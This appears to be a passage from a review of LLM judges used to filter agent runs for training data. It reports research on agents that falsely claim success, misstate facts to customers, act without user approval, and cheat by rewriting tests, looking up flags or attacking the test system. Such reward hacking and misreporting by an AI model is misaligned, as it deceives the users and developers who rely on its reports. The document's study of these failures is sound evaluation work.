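All of these judges are now out of date. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a precision of 89% and a recall of 54%, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning had 81% and 65%. The published percentages fit a sample with 92 successful runs and 200 failed ones, which gives these counts:

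| Judge | Runs accepted | Failures among them | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 6 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 74 | 14 | 32 |

The 70% ceiling no longer holds, but of the two judges, the one that is better at keeping failures out also rejects almost half of the good runs. The Universal Verifier makes a similar tradeoff. Not every model is this strict. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers 931 runs on phones, reports that different models make opposite kinds of error on the hardest cases.

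These tests may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the runs come from agents of early 2025 and a stronger agent's failures can be harder to spot. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judge code changes by 35 coding agents on the same 250 software problems. The judges saw the problem and the code, and Li compared their verdicts with test results. The more problems an agent solved according to the tests, the more often the judges accepted its failed attempts. The pattern held when Li compared agents on the same problem, and also across eight versions of a different coding agent. The data don't show why, but failed code from a strong agent may be closer to working, or may just look more professional. Either way, a developer who switches to a stronger teacher can't assume that the judge's old error rates still apply.

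### When the agent claims success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent says it completed a task that it failed. The runs came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents handle requests to an airline, a shop and a telephone company while a model plays the customer. A program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one.

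Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases like "successfully" or "has been" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. By this method, 616 failed runs were false successes and 753 were honest failures. The other 361 were ambiguous because the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its reasoning text, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action must have worked instead of checking.

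Advani then tested whether judges could distinguish false successes from real ones, using about 100 of each. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, which Advani converted into a suspicion score s between 0 and 1. If a judge was 95% confident that a task was complete, the suspicion score was 0.05. The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success F gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success T, with ties counting as half:

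AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ P(s(F) = s(T))

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the false success as more suspicious scores 1. Advani tried five prompts on five judges, and tried a sixth on three of them that included the full task specification with the expected actions.

| Judge | Full record | Closing message removed | All agent prose removed | Checklist | Turn by turn | Task specification added |
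|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | |

None of the 28 results exceeded 0.65. Advani attributes this to judges taking confident closing language as evidence of completion. Removing the closing message raised four judges' scores by less than 0.08 each and lowered the fifth's, but it should have helped much more if that were the main problem. Removing everything the agent wrote, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, helped three judges and hurt two. With about 100 runs in each group, chance alone can produce differences of this size.

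Giving the judges the expected actions also helped very little, which is surprising because they could have compared these with the agent's actual tool calls. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. But some of it may have been missing. Advani describes a text format for the runs that cuts tool results to 300 characters, and if the judges received this format, the record that would have exposed the failure may have been cut.

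The direct evidence on how confident language affects judges is mixed. Three judges gave runs that ended in an admission of failure suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended in a claim of success. But an admission is good evidence of failure, so a sensible judge would show the same gap. In a smaller test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages as confident claims and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs. The closing message clearly affected the verdicts, but the rewriting both removed an admission and added a claim, so the test can't separate their effects.

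Li tested the same idea on coding tasks by randomly varying whether judges saw the agent's final message. Seeing it did not make them accept more failed code. This may be because a judge can read the code itself, whereas in customer service the judge must rely on what the tools returned. On web tasks, *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that changing only the agent's reasoning text can change judges' verdicts.

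### A word counter that beat the judges

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the customer-service runs. They count words and word pairs, give less weight to common ones, and learn which tend to appear in false successes. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data, well above any judge's.

The classifier had two advantages over the judges. It learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have, and Advani had used certain phrases to define the labels. Two checks suggest that it learned more than those phrases. Removing its 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the score by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message gave 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the closing message alone. But these scores match those from random splits, where other runs of the same tasks appear in the training set, so the classifier may have learned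 to recognise difficult tasks. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its average score was only 0.67.

Advani's practical comparison is also unfair to the judges. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

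### How far the result extends

Labels assigned by matching text patterns can be wrong. Human labels agreed with them in 91.5% of 200 cases, but that sample left out the ambiguous runs. The patterns also can't show which part of a claim was false. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and reports that the booking has been cancelled, the statement is true, but the run counts as a false success.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents record in a database whether they succeeded, so Advani did not have to rely on wording. Agents claimed success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. This supports the finding that false success is common, though the agents ran on old models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and Advani had to exclude two agent designs that report success whenever they finish.

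The best judge scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence that judges can't detect failure, because the test was different. The judges were given lists of the agent's calls to the apps and had to separate false successes, where the agent failed but claimed success, from honest failures, where it reported failing. Since both kinds of run had failed, a perfect judge of completion would rate them the same and score 0.5. The word-count method scored 0.95 on the same contrast, so it could predict whether a failing agent would report its failure.

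The study has a single author, and its strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several releases old. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.93 on Subramanian's sample from AgentRewardBench, but many of the failures in that benchmark are easier to recognise. Rosset and colleagues found that 70% of its failed runs had reached their step limit. A judge that does well on unfinished runs may still do badly on runs in which the agent stops and reports success.

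### A second party who can check

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% (15 of 442) in the telephone tasks. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent can inspect or change the database, but in the telephone tasks the simulated customer also controls a device and can check whether a repair worked. If the agent says that mobile data is back and the customer replies that it isn't, the agent has to continue or admit failure.

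This explanation is plausible, but the telephone tasks differ in other ways. Fixing a connection is a different job from issuing a refund, and the agent describes it in different words. Several of Advani's patterns match mentions of refunds, bookings and cancellations, and none would match "your data is working again". But wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if all the ambiguous telephone runs were false successes, the share would rise only to 21%. A better test would give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result. Advani had only one setting with such a customer and presents the effect as a hypothesis.

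### Long records

Evidence is also easier to miss in a long record. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with software debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 records of agents answering research questions and fixing software. Models then had to find each error and name its type. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of the errors in the research records and 5% in the software records. The software records averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Scores tended to fall as records got longer, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.38 on the three main measures.

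Finding every error is much harder than deciding whether a run succeeded. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules to provoke mistakes. Faulty formatting and ignored instructions made up 42% of all the marked errors, and many of these had little effect. A judge could miss most of them and still decide correctly whether a run succeeded.

Newer models have the same difficulty with length. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method for finding the step that caused a failure. With GLM-5.2, the method found the exact step in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17% of runs with 33 to 130. The median item in *AgentHorizon*, the benchmark of human desktop work, would fall in the longer group. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) suggests a reason. Annotators examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of them critical. Longer runs contained more errors. A judge therefore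 has to work out which errors the agent later corrected and which one caused the failure.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs. A Gemini model's accuracy fell fairly little when it could reason first, so reasoning may help. These results matter most to developers who try to save the good steps of a failed run, since they need to know where the run went wrong.

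### People misjudge runs too

The precision figures for AgentRewardBench treat the experts' labels as correct. To check the labels' consistency, Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's runs on one set of tasks, and the two annotators agreed on 89.3%. Outside annotators labelled 106 runs for Rosset and colleagues, and disagreed about the outcome of 22 before they saw the verifier's verdict.

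Some disagreements come from unclear instructions, but people also accept a run because it looks right, the same mistake Lù and colleagues found in model judges. Annotators changed 34 judgements after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasons, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at several parcel shops because such shops usually offer them, although no screenshot showed that these shops did.

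An expert working with Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs from AgentRewardBench that the original experts had passed, and rejected 8. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. By this reviewer's standard, the original experts' precision was 73%, barely better than that of the best 2025 judges. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong passes could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. The reviewer also applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines and didn't look for successful runs that the experts had wrongly failed.

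If the experts labelled some failed runs as successful, strict judges would look worse than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 50 of the 92 runs that the experts had labelled successful, a recall of 54%. If about 25 of those runs had really failed and the judge had rejected all of them, its recall would be 50 out of 67, or 75%.

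## When the judge is related to the model it judges

Any judge can accept a failed run, but a judge that is the same model as the teacher, or a close relative of it, brings two extra risks, which are often confused. This arrangement is common. In GUI-360°, for example, GPT-4.1 judged its own runs. The first risk is that the judge may favour work that resembles its own. In the expenses workbook, it might rate a run highly because the agent's report is written the way the judge would write it. The second is that the judge may share the teacher's blind spots and accept a wrong result without favouring anyone. It might accept the total of 445 because it, too, overlooked the trip filed under "Train". Hiding which model produced the run could reduce favouritism, but it would not help the judge notice the missing trip.

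### Self-preference

A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output above other output that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then chose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. All three favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 also picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the preference grew stronger. This suggests that recognition contributes to self-preference, though Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

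A model's preference for its own work can also be justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model compared with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own output every time. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used questions with checkable answers. On maths problems that only one of two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this error.

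The 86% that Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference need not involve favouritism, because a model that solved a problem wrongly may make the same mistake again when it checks the answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removes writing style as a cue by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had picked a set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had really picked it. Developers can therefore reduce the bias by deleting model names from a run before judging it, although the agent's reasoning text will still have a recognisable style.

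### Preference leakage

The bias can also reach a student that the judge has never met. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied students trained on data from a model related to the judge. The generator and the judge can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
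- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Preference leakage occurs when this relationship inflates the student's score. Formally,

E[S_J(y | x)] > E[S_J′(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the student's answer, and S is the score a judge gives that answer. J is a judge related to the generator, and J′ is an unrelated judge that assesses quality equally well. The judges must be equally good because otherwise J might give higher scores only because it is a worse judge.

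To measure the effect, Li and colleagues gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B. They then fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers, starting from versions without instruction training so that these student models hadn't already learned another model's style. The students answered questions from two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers judged which of two students' answers was better.

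Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's answers. The preference leakage score for two models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ]

where A(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives its own student 60% as well. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, each judge is 10 points above that average for its own student, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table shows the measured scores, averaged over the two benchmarks.

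| Models that generate and judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are otherwise evenly matched, a score of 27.9% means that each wins about 64% of comparisons when its own judge decides and 36% when the other judge does, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

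The near-zero scores in the last row are harder to interpret. Leaving ties aside, two students' win rates add up to 100%, so the score depends only on how far the two judges disagree. If GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 favor the same kind of answer, their score will be close to zero even if both overrate it. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased either, and the main experiment had no human verdicts to compare the judges with.

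The bias was weaker when the judge was more distantly related to the model that generated the training data. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% when the same model was generator and judge, 8.9% when the judge was a close relative (such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o), and 2.8% when it was an older relative (such as GPT-3.5-turbo). The bias weakened little when a student trained on the judge's output generated the data for a second student. The score was still 19.3% with the original prompts and 22.3% with new ones.

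Li and colleagues also mixed the generated answers with human-written ones or with answers from many other models. The bias grew with the share of data from the related model, and they found no threshold below which it vanished. It also depended heavily on the training method. The bias was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the answers, which is how student models usually learn from agent runs, but 5.2% after training on the generator's choices between two answers.

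The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students, so recognition probably doesn't explain the bias. Style explains part of it, since the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style. Bias was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming questions.

These results all come from comparing pairs of chat answers, whereas a filter for agent runs usually classifies a single run as a success or failure. If the task is to put a total in a particular spreadsheet cell, style should matter less, much as it did for maths. Style may matter more when the judge can see only the agent's own account of the run.

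### Does it happen with agent runs?

There is little direct evidence from agents, and it doesn't settle the question. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested 25 models as judges on 1,000 pairs of customer-service runs. Both runs in a pair came from the same model doing the same task, but hidden instructions made one better on a given criterion, such as friendliness or resolving the problem. Each judge scored the runs separately from 0 to 1 and was correct if it gave the better run the higher score. Three of the judges had also produced the runs, so Chang and colleagues compared each one's accuracy on its own runs with its accuracy on the rest. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

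| Judge | Own runs | Other runs | Gap in points | Average gap of all 25 judges on the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 77.4% | +9.1 | +7.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 68.9% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| nemotron-lightning-3.5 | 52.1% | 67.8% | −15.7 | −7.6 |

Chang and colleagues find no systematic self-preference and conclude that the gaps mostly reflect how hard each model's runs are to judge. Difficulty explains most of the +9.1 gap, since judges in general found gpt-oss-120b's runs easy to judge. It explains only about half of the −15.7 gap, so nemotron-lightning-3.5 was unusually bad at judging its own runs.

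But this test could easily miss favouritism. If a judge adds 0.2 to the score of every run it produced, both runs in a pair gain 0.2 and their order stays the same. A filter with a fixed threshold would let more of that model's failed runs through, yet the judge's accuracy in *PADMÉ* wouldn't change. If the bonus pushed both runs to the maximum score, they would tie, and a tie counts as an error. A favoured model's runs could then appear harder to judge.

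*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge agents that handled complaints from simulated customers. One of those agents also ran on GPT-5. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fair the outcome was. Averaged over five industries, the DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent scored 3.65 and the GPT-5 agent 3.58, so the judge didn't put its own model first. It could still have inflated the GPT-5 agent's score, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's real lead may have been larger.

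### Shared blind spots

A judge can inflate a related model's score because both make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice answers from public leaderboards and used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge never read the other models' writing, so it couldn't have favored their style. It still overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for some models from the same company as the judge.

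Such coincidences are common. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found the reverse problem, that a judge underrates models better than itself because it can't recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A filter like this would discard a strong teacher's successes on the hardest tasks.

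*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency when judges did read the answers. Nine judges, given no reference solution, marked free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

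Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' mistakes were, beyond the similarity expected by chance given their accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but they acknowledge that they haven't established its cause. A shared misconception could produce it without any preference. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

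### When two judges agree

Developers sometimes check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a second judge. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline in which agents hand parts of a task to other agents and decide which files and tools those agents may use. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, carried them out and judged the runs. The researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 randomly chosen runs as well, and the two models agreed on 91% of the overall verdicts.

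GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 91 of the 100 runs, far more than chance would produce. GLM-5.2 accepted 65% of all 4,413 runs. If GPT-6 Sol accepts about the same share, two judges deciding at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time, so Cohen's κ is about 0.80. But the paper reports no human labels for these runs, and agreement between judges can't replace them. Exactly one judge is right each time they disagree on a yes-or-no question, so with nine disagreements their average accuracy on the 100 runs can't exceed 95.5%. The agreement sets no useful lower limit on their accuracy, because both could be wrong about any of the other 91 runs.

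The paper has better evidence that the judge's verdicts carry some information. When the researchers selected runs at random instead of using the judge, the student's task completion fell from 56.6% to 49.2%. This comparison doesn't show how many failed runs the judge accepted.

How much a second opinion is worth depends on how often the judges make the same mistake. Suppose each of two judges accepts a share p of the failed runs, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those runs. The share that both accept is

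p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two judges each accept 20% of the failed runs and their errors are independent, both accept 0.2² = 4% of those runs. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both accept 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, or three times as many.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two chat answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express what a panel of n judges is worth, Hossain and colleagues use

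n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. For these three models, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Large panels don't escape the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent ones on tasks of logical inference, and that adding more than five brought almost no benefit.

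### What a judge from another family adds

Choosing a judge from another model family removes the most direct source of self-preference and should reduce preference leakage. It helps less with blind spots that the families share. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of judges to check product data for online shops, found that the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

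Suppose a developer has 400 successful runs and 600 failed ones. Each judge rejects 30% of the successes and accepts 20% of the failures, and the filter keeps a run only if every judge accepts it. If the correlations from *SynthAVE* hold for both kinds of error, the results are:

| Filter | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Two judges from one family (0.53) | 241 | 75 | 76% |
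| Two judges from different families (0.34) | 225 | 57 | 80% |
| Two independent judges | 196 | 24 | 89% |

Adding a judge from a second model family improves the filter, but by much less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. It also discards more good runs, because judges that make different mistakes reject different successful runs.

Using judges from different companies may help even less when the judges are among the strongest models. In the chat comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. On one dataset, adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to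 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On another dataset the mixed panel did best, so a developer needs some trusted labels to choose between the panels.

Labels can also help correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on answers that people had already compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from related models than answers from other models. The gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after they changed the judge's instructions. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

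Even an unbiased judge from another model family can't use evidence missing from the record, such as a payment that none of the screenshots show.

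## Faults that a success filter does not look for

A judge that only checked whether the agent reached the right result would let some bad runs into a dataset, even if it saw all the evidence and never made a mistake. Suppose the agent with the expenses workbook can't tell which trips count as travel, so it opens a colleague's private file and copies the total from there. Cell B1 is correct, so the run passes a state check, and the student learns to look in other people's files.

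### Right results, wrong conduct

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for misconduct in runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. They used the airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Agents have to follow written rules in these tasks. To pass the paper's test, a successful run also had to meet six requirements.

| Requirement | Violation in a "successful" run |
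|---|---|
| Actions follow the rules | Offering a $100 certificate to a customer who wasn't entitled to one |
| Statements about the rules are true | Inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| The agent does what it says | Agreeing to transfer the customer to a person and never doing it |
| Statements match the retrieved data | Announcing a 5 pm departure when the system showed 11 pm |
| The agent respects the customer's wishes | Charging $209 after the customer had agreed to $69 |
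| The agent answers direct questions | Transferring the customer with a question still open |

In one run, a passenger with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called the passenger a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so the run got full marks.

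The table shows how often each agent succeeded, first by the benchmark's own standard and then with the six requirements added.

| Agent | Shop | Shop, stricter test | Airline | Airline, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one requirement, as did 78% of Mistral's successes in the airline tasks. Advani points out that these runs don't overlap with false successes, in which the agent claims a result it never reached.

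The stricter test relies on GPT-5 as the judge, and GPT-5 was also one of the three agents. As judge, it received the rules, the expected solution and the full conversation. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 124. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations are real, but it can't show how many the judge missed, or whether it missed more in GPT-5's own runs.

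To remedy this, a developer collecting training data could reject every run with a violation, but that would discard about a quarter of GPT-5's successes and three quarters of Mistral's. Cao and colleagues used this rule to score agents, not to select training data, so its effect on a model trained on the remaining runs is unknown. The rule also treats a needless transfer as severely as an invented price, and they suggest weighting violations by risk instead. A developer could then keep runs with trivial faults, but someone would have to decide which faults are trivial.

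### Asking before irreversible steps

Fara-1.5's pipeline has a narrower filter for conduct. Awadallah and colleagues call a step a critical point if the agent should consult the user before taking it. To find these steps, a judge reads the request, looks at the pages the agent visited, and answers three questions:

- Has the user authorised the irreversible action, such as submitting a form or paying?
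- Has the user given all the details of the task, such as travel dates?
- Has the user supplied the personal data that the website requires?

The answers can combine in eight ways, and the agent should behave differently for each. For "Please book me a flight", all three answers are no, so the agent should ask for the dates and the passenger's data, then ask again before it submits the booking. If the user supplies everything and adds "submit it", the agent should finish without interrupting. Other requests get mixed answers. For example, a user might ask to register for a named workshop on a given date and provide a name and phone number, but not give permission to submit. The agent should then fill in every page and stop before pressing the last button.

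The judge's classification goes into the rubric for the run, and a separate check compares the agent's behaviour with it. The filter rejects any run that crosses a critical point without approval, even if the booking is exactly what the user wanted. This catches a fault that the Universal Verifier's general search for side effects might miss, because the user requested the action and only the permission is missing.

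A simpler filter could reject every run with an irreversible step, but a student trained on the remaining runs would see no examples of finishing a purchase. Awadallah and colleagues say that users in internal studies of Fara-1.5 had smoother interactions and better control over their tasks, but the studies don't separate the effect of this check from those of the pipeline's other improvements. The judge can also misclassify a run because it identifies required fields from the pages the agent visited. If the agent never opened the page that asks for a passport number, the judge may conclude that the user had supplied all the required information.

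### Teachers that cheat

An agent can also reach the right result by a forbidden shortcut. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Its cybersecurity tests ask models to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some models searched for the solution online or attacked the system running the test. A flag obtained this way is still correct, so it passes a check of the answer.

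AISI ran each model 475 times. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4, the teacher for Fara-1.5, cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the language model that counted the cases may have missed some.

These rates come from cybersecurity tests, and a teacher may cheat less often when booking restaurants. The differences between models still matter when developers choose a teacher. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's finding that training techniques, not just capability, substantially shape cheating, so the teacher that solves the most tasks may not be the one that cheats least.

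A small amount of cheating can have a large effect later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models two files that they could edit. One held an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model has to combine numbers to reach a target, and the other held the test of the answer. When the teacher, o4-mini, failed to find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that it always passed. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 runs and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The teacher had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200 runs.

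They then trained student models in two stages, first to imitate the accepted runs and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without the imitation stage, but several others did with it, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Cheating rates were close to zero right after imitation, so checking the models then would have suggested that the data was harmless. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and some smaller models cheated only modestly.

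The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. These solutions cheated in other ways, such as copying expected answers from the tests into the program. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

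The most effective remedy Khalifa and colleagues tried was to delete the cheating runs before the imitation stage, which kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy. Identifying the cheating runs requires checking the real answer, which is easy in arithmetic but hard in most agent tasks. Without a judge or the right answer, a program can still compare the test file with the original and reject any run that changed it, but this doesn't catch an agent that looks up the solution online instead.

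*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for training a coding model that combines several of these defences. The developers test each submission in a separate environment, so the agent's changes to its own environment can't affect the verdict. They also remove later versions of the code from the repository's history, where the agent could find the solution. A judge then examines the submissions that pass, and those it identifies as successful cheats get no reward. The first two defences make cheating harder even if the judge is inaccurate.

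### Cheating learned from honest solutions

Deleting every cheat may not be enough if the remaining runs contain reasoning about cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, a filter that checked the real answer would have removed the problem. But in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained on data in which every solution was honest and still produced a reward hacker, a model that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

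The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a program can pass every test only by special-casing that one. They also instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time. They drew ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. They also checked the data by hand and found two or three cheats that their judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.

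They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions but left out the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. When they trained it on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it cheated less.

The researchers attribute this to the student learning from the reasoning as well as from the code. Half of the 146 reasoning texts mention the tests, 32% include an intention to pass them, and 20% identify an incorrect test. In one example, a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considers a workaround for the incorrect tests, but decides to write the correct logic first and does so. Fine-tuning makes all of this text more probable, including the thought about a workaround. Because the instruction is missing, the student also learns to produce such thoughts unprompted.

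To test this, they trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the training data left out the instruction than when it kept it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a hidden signal that only a copy of the teacher can pick up, though such a signal may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini. Training on the code without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly.

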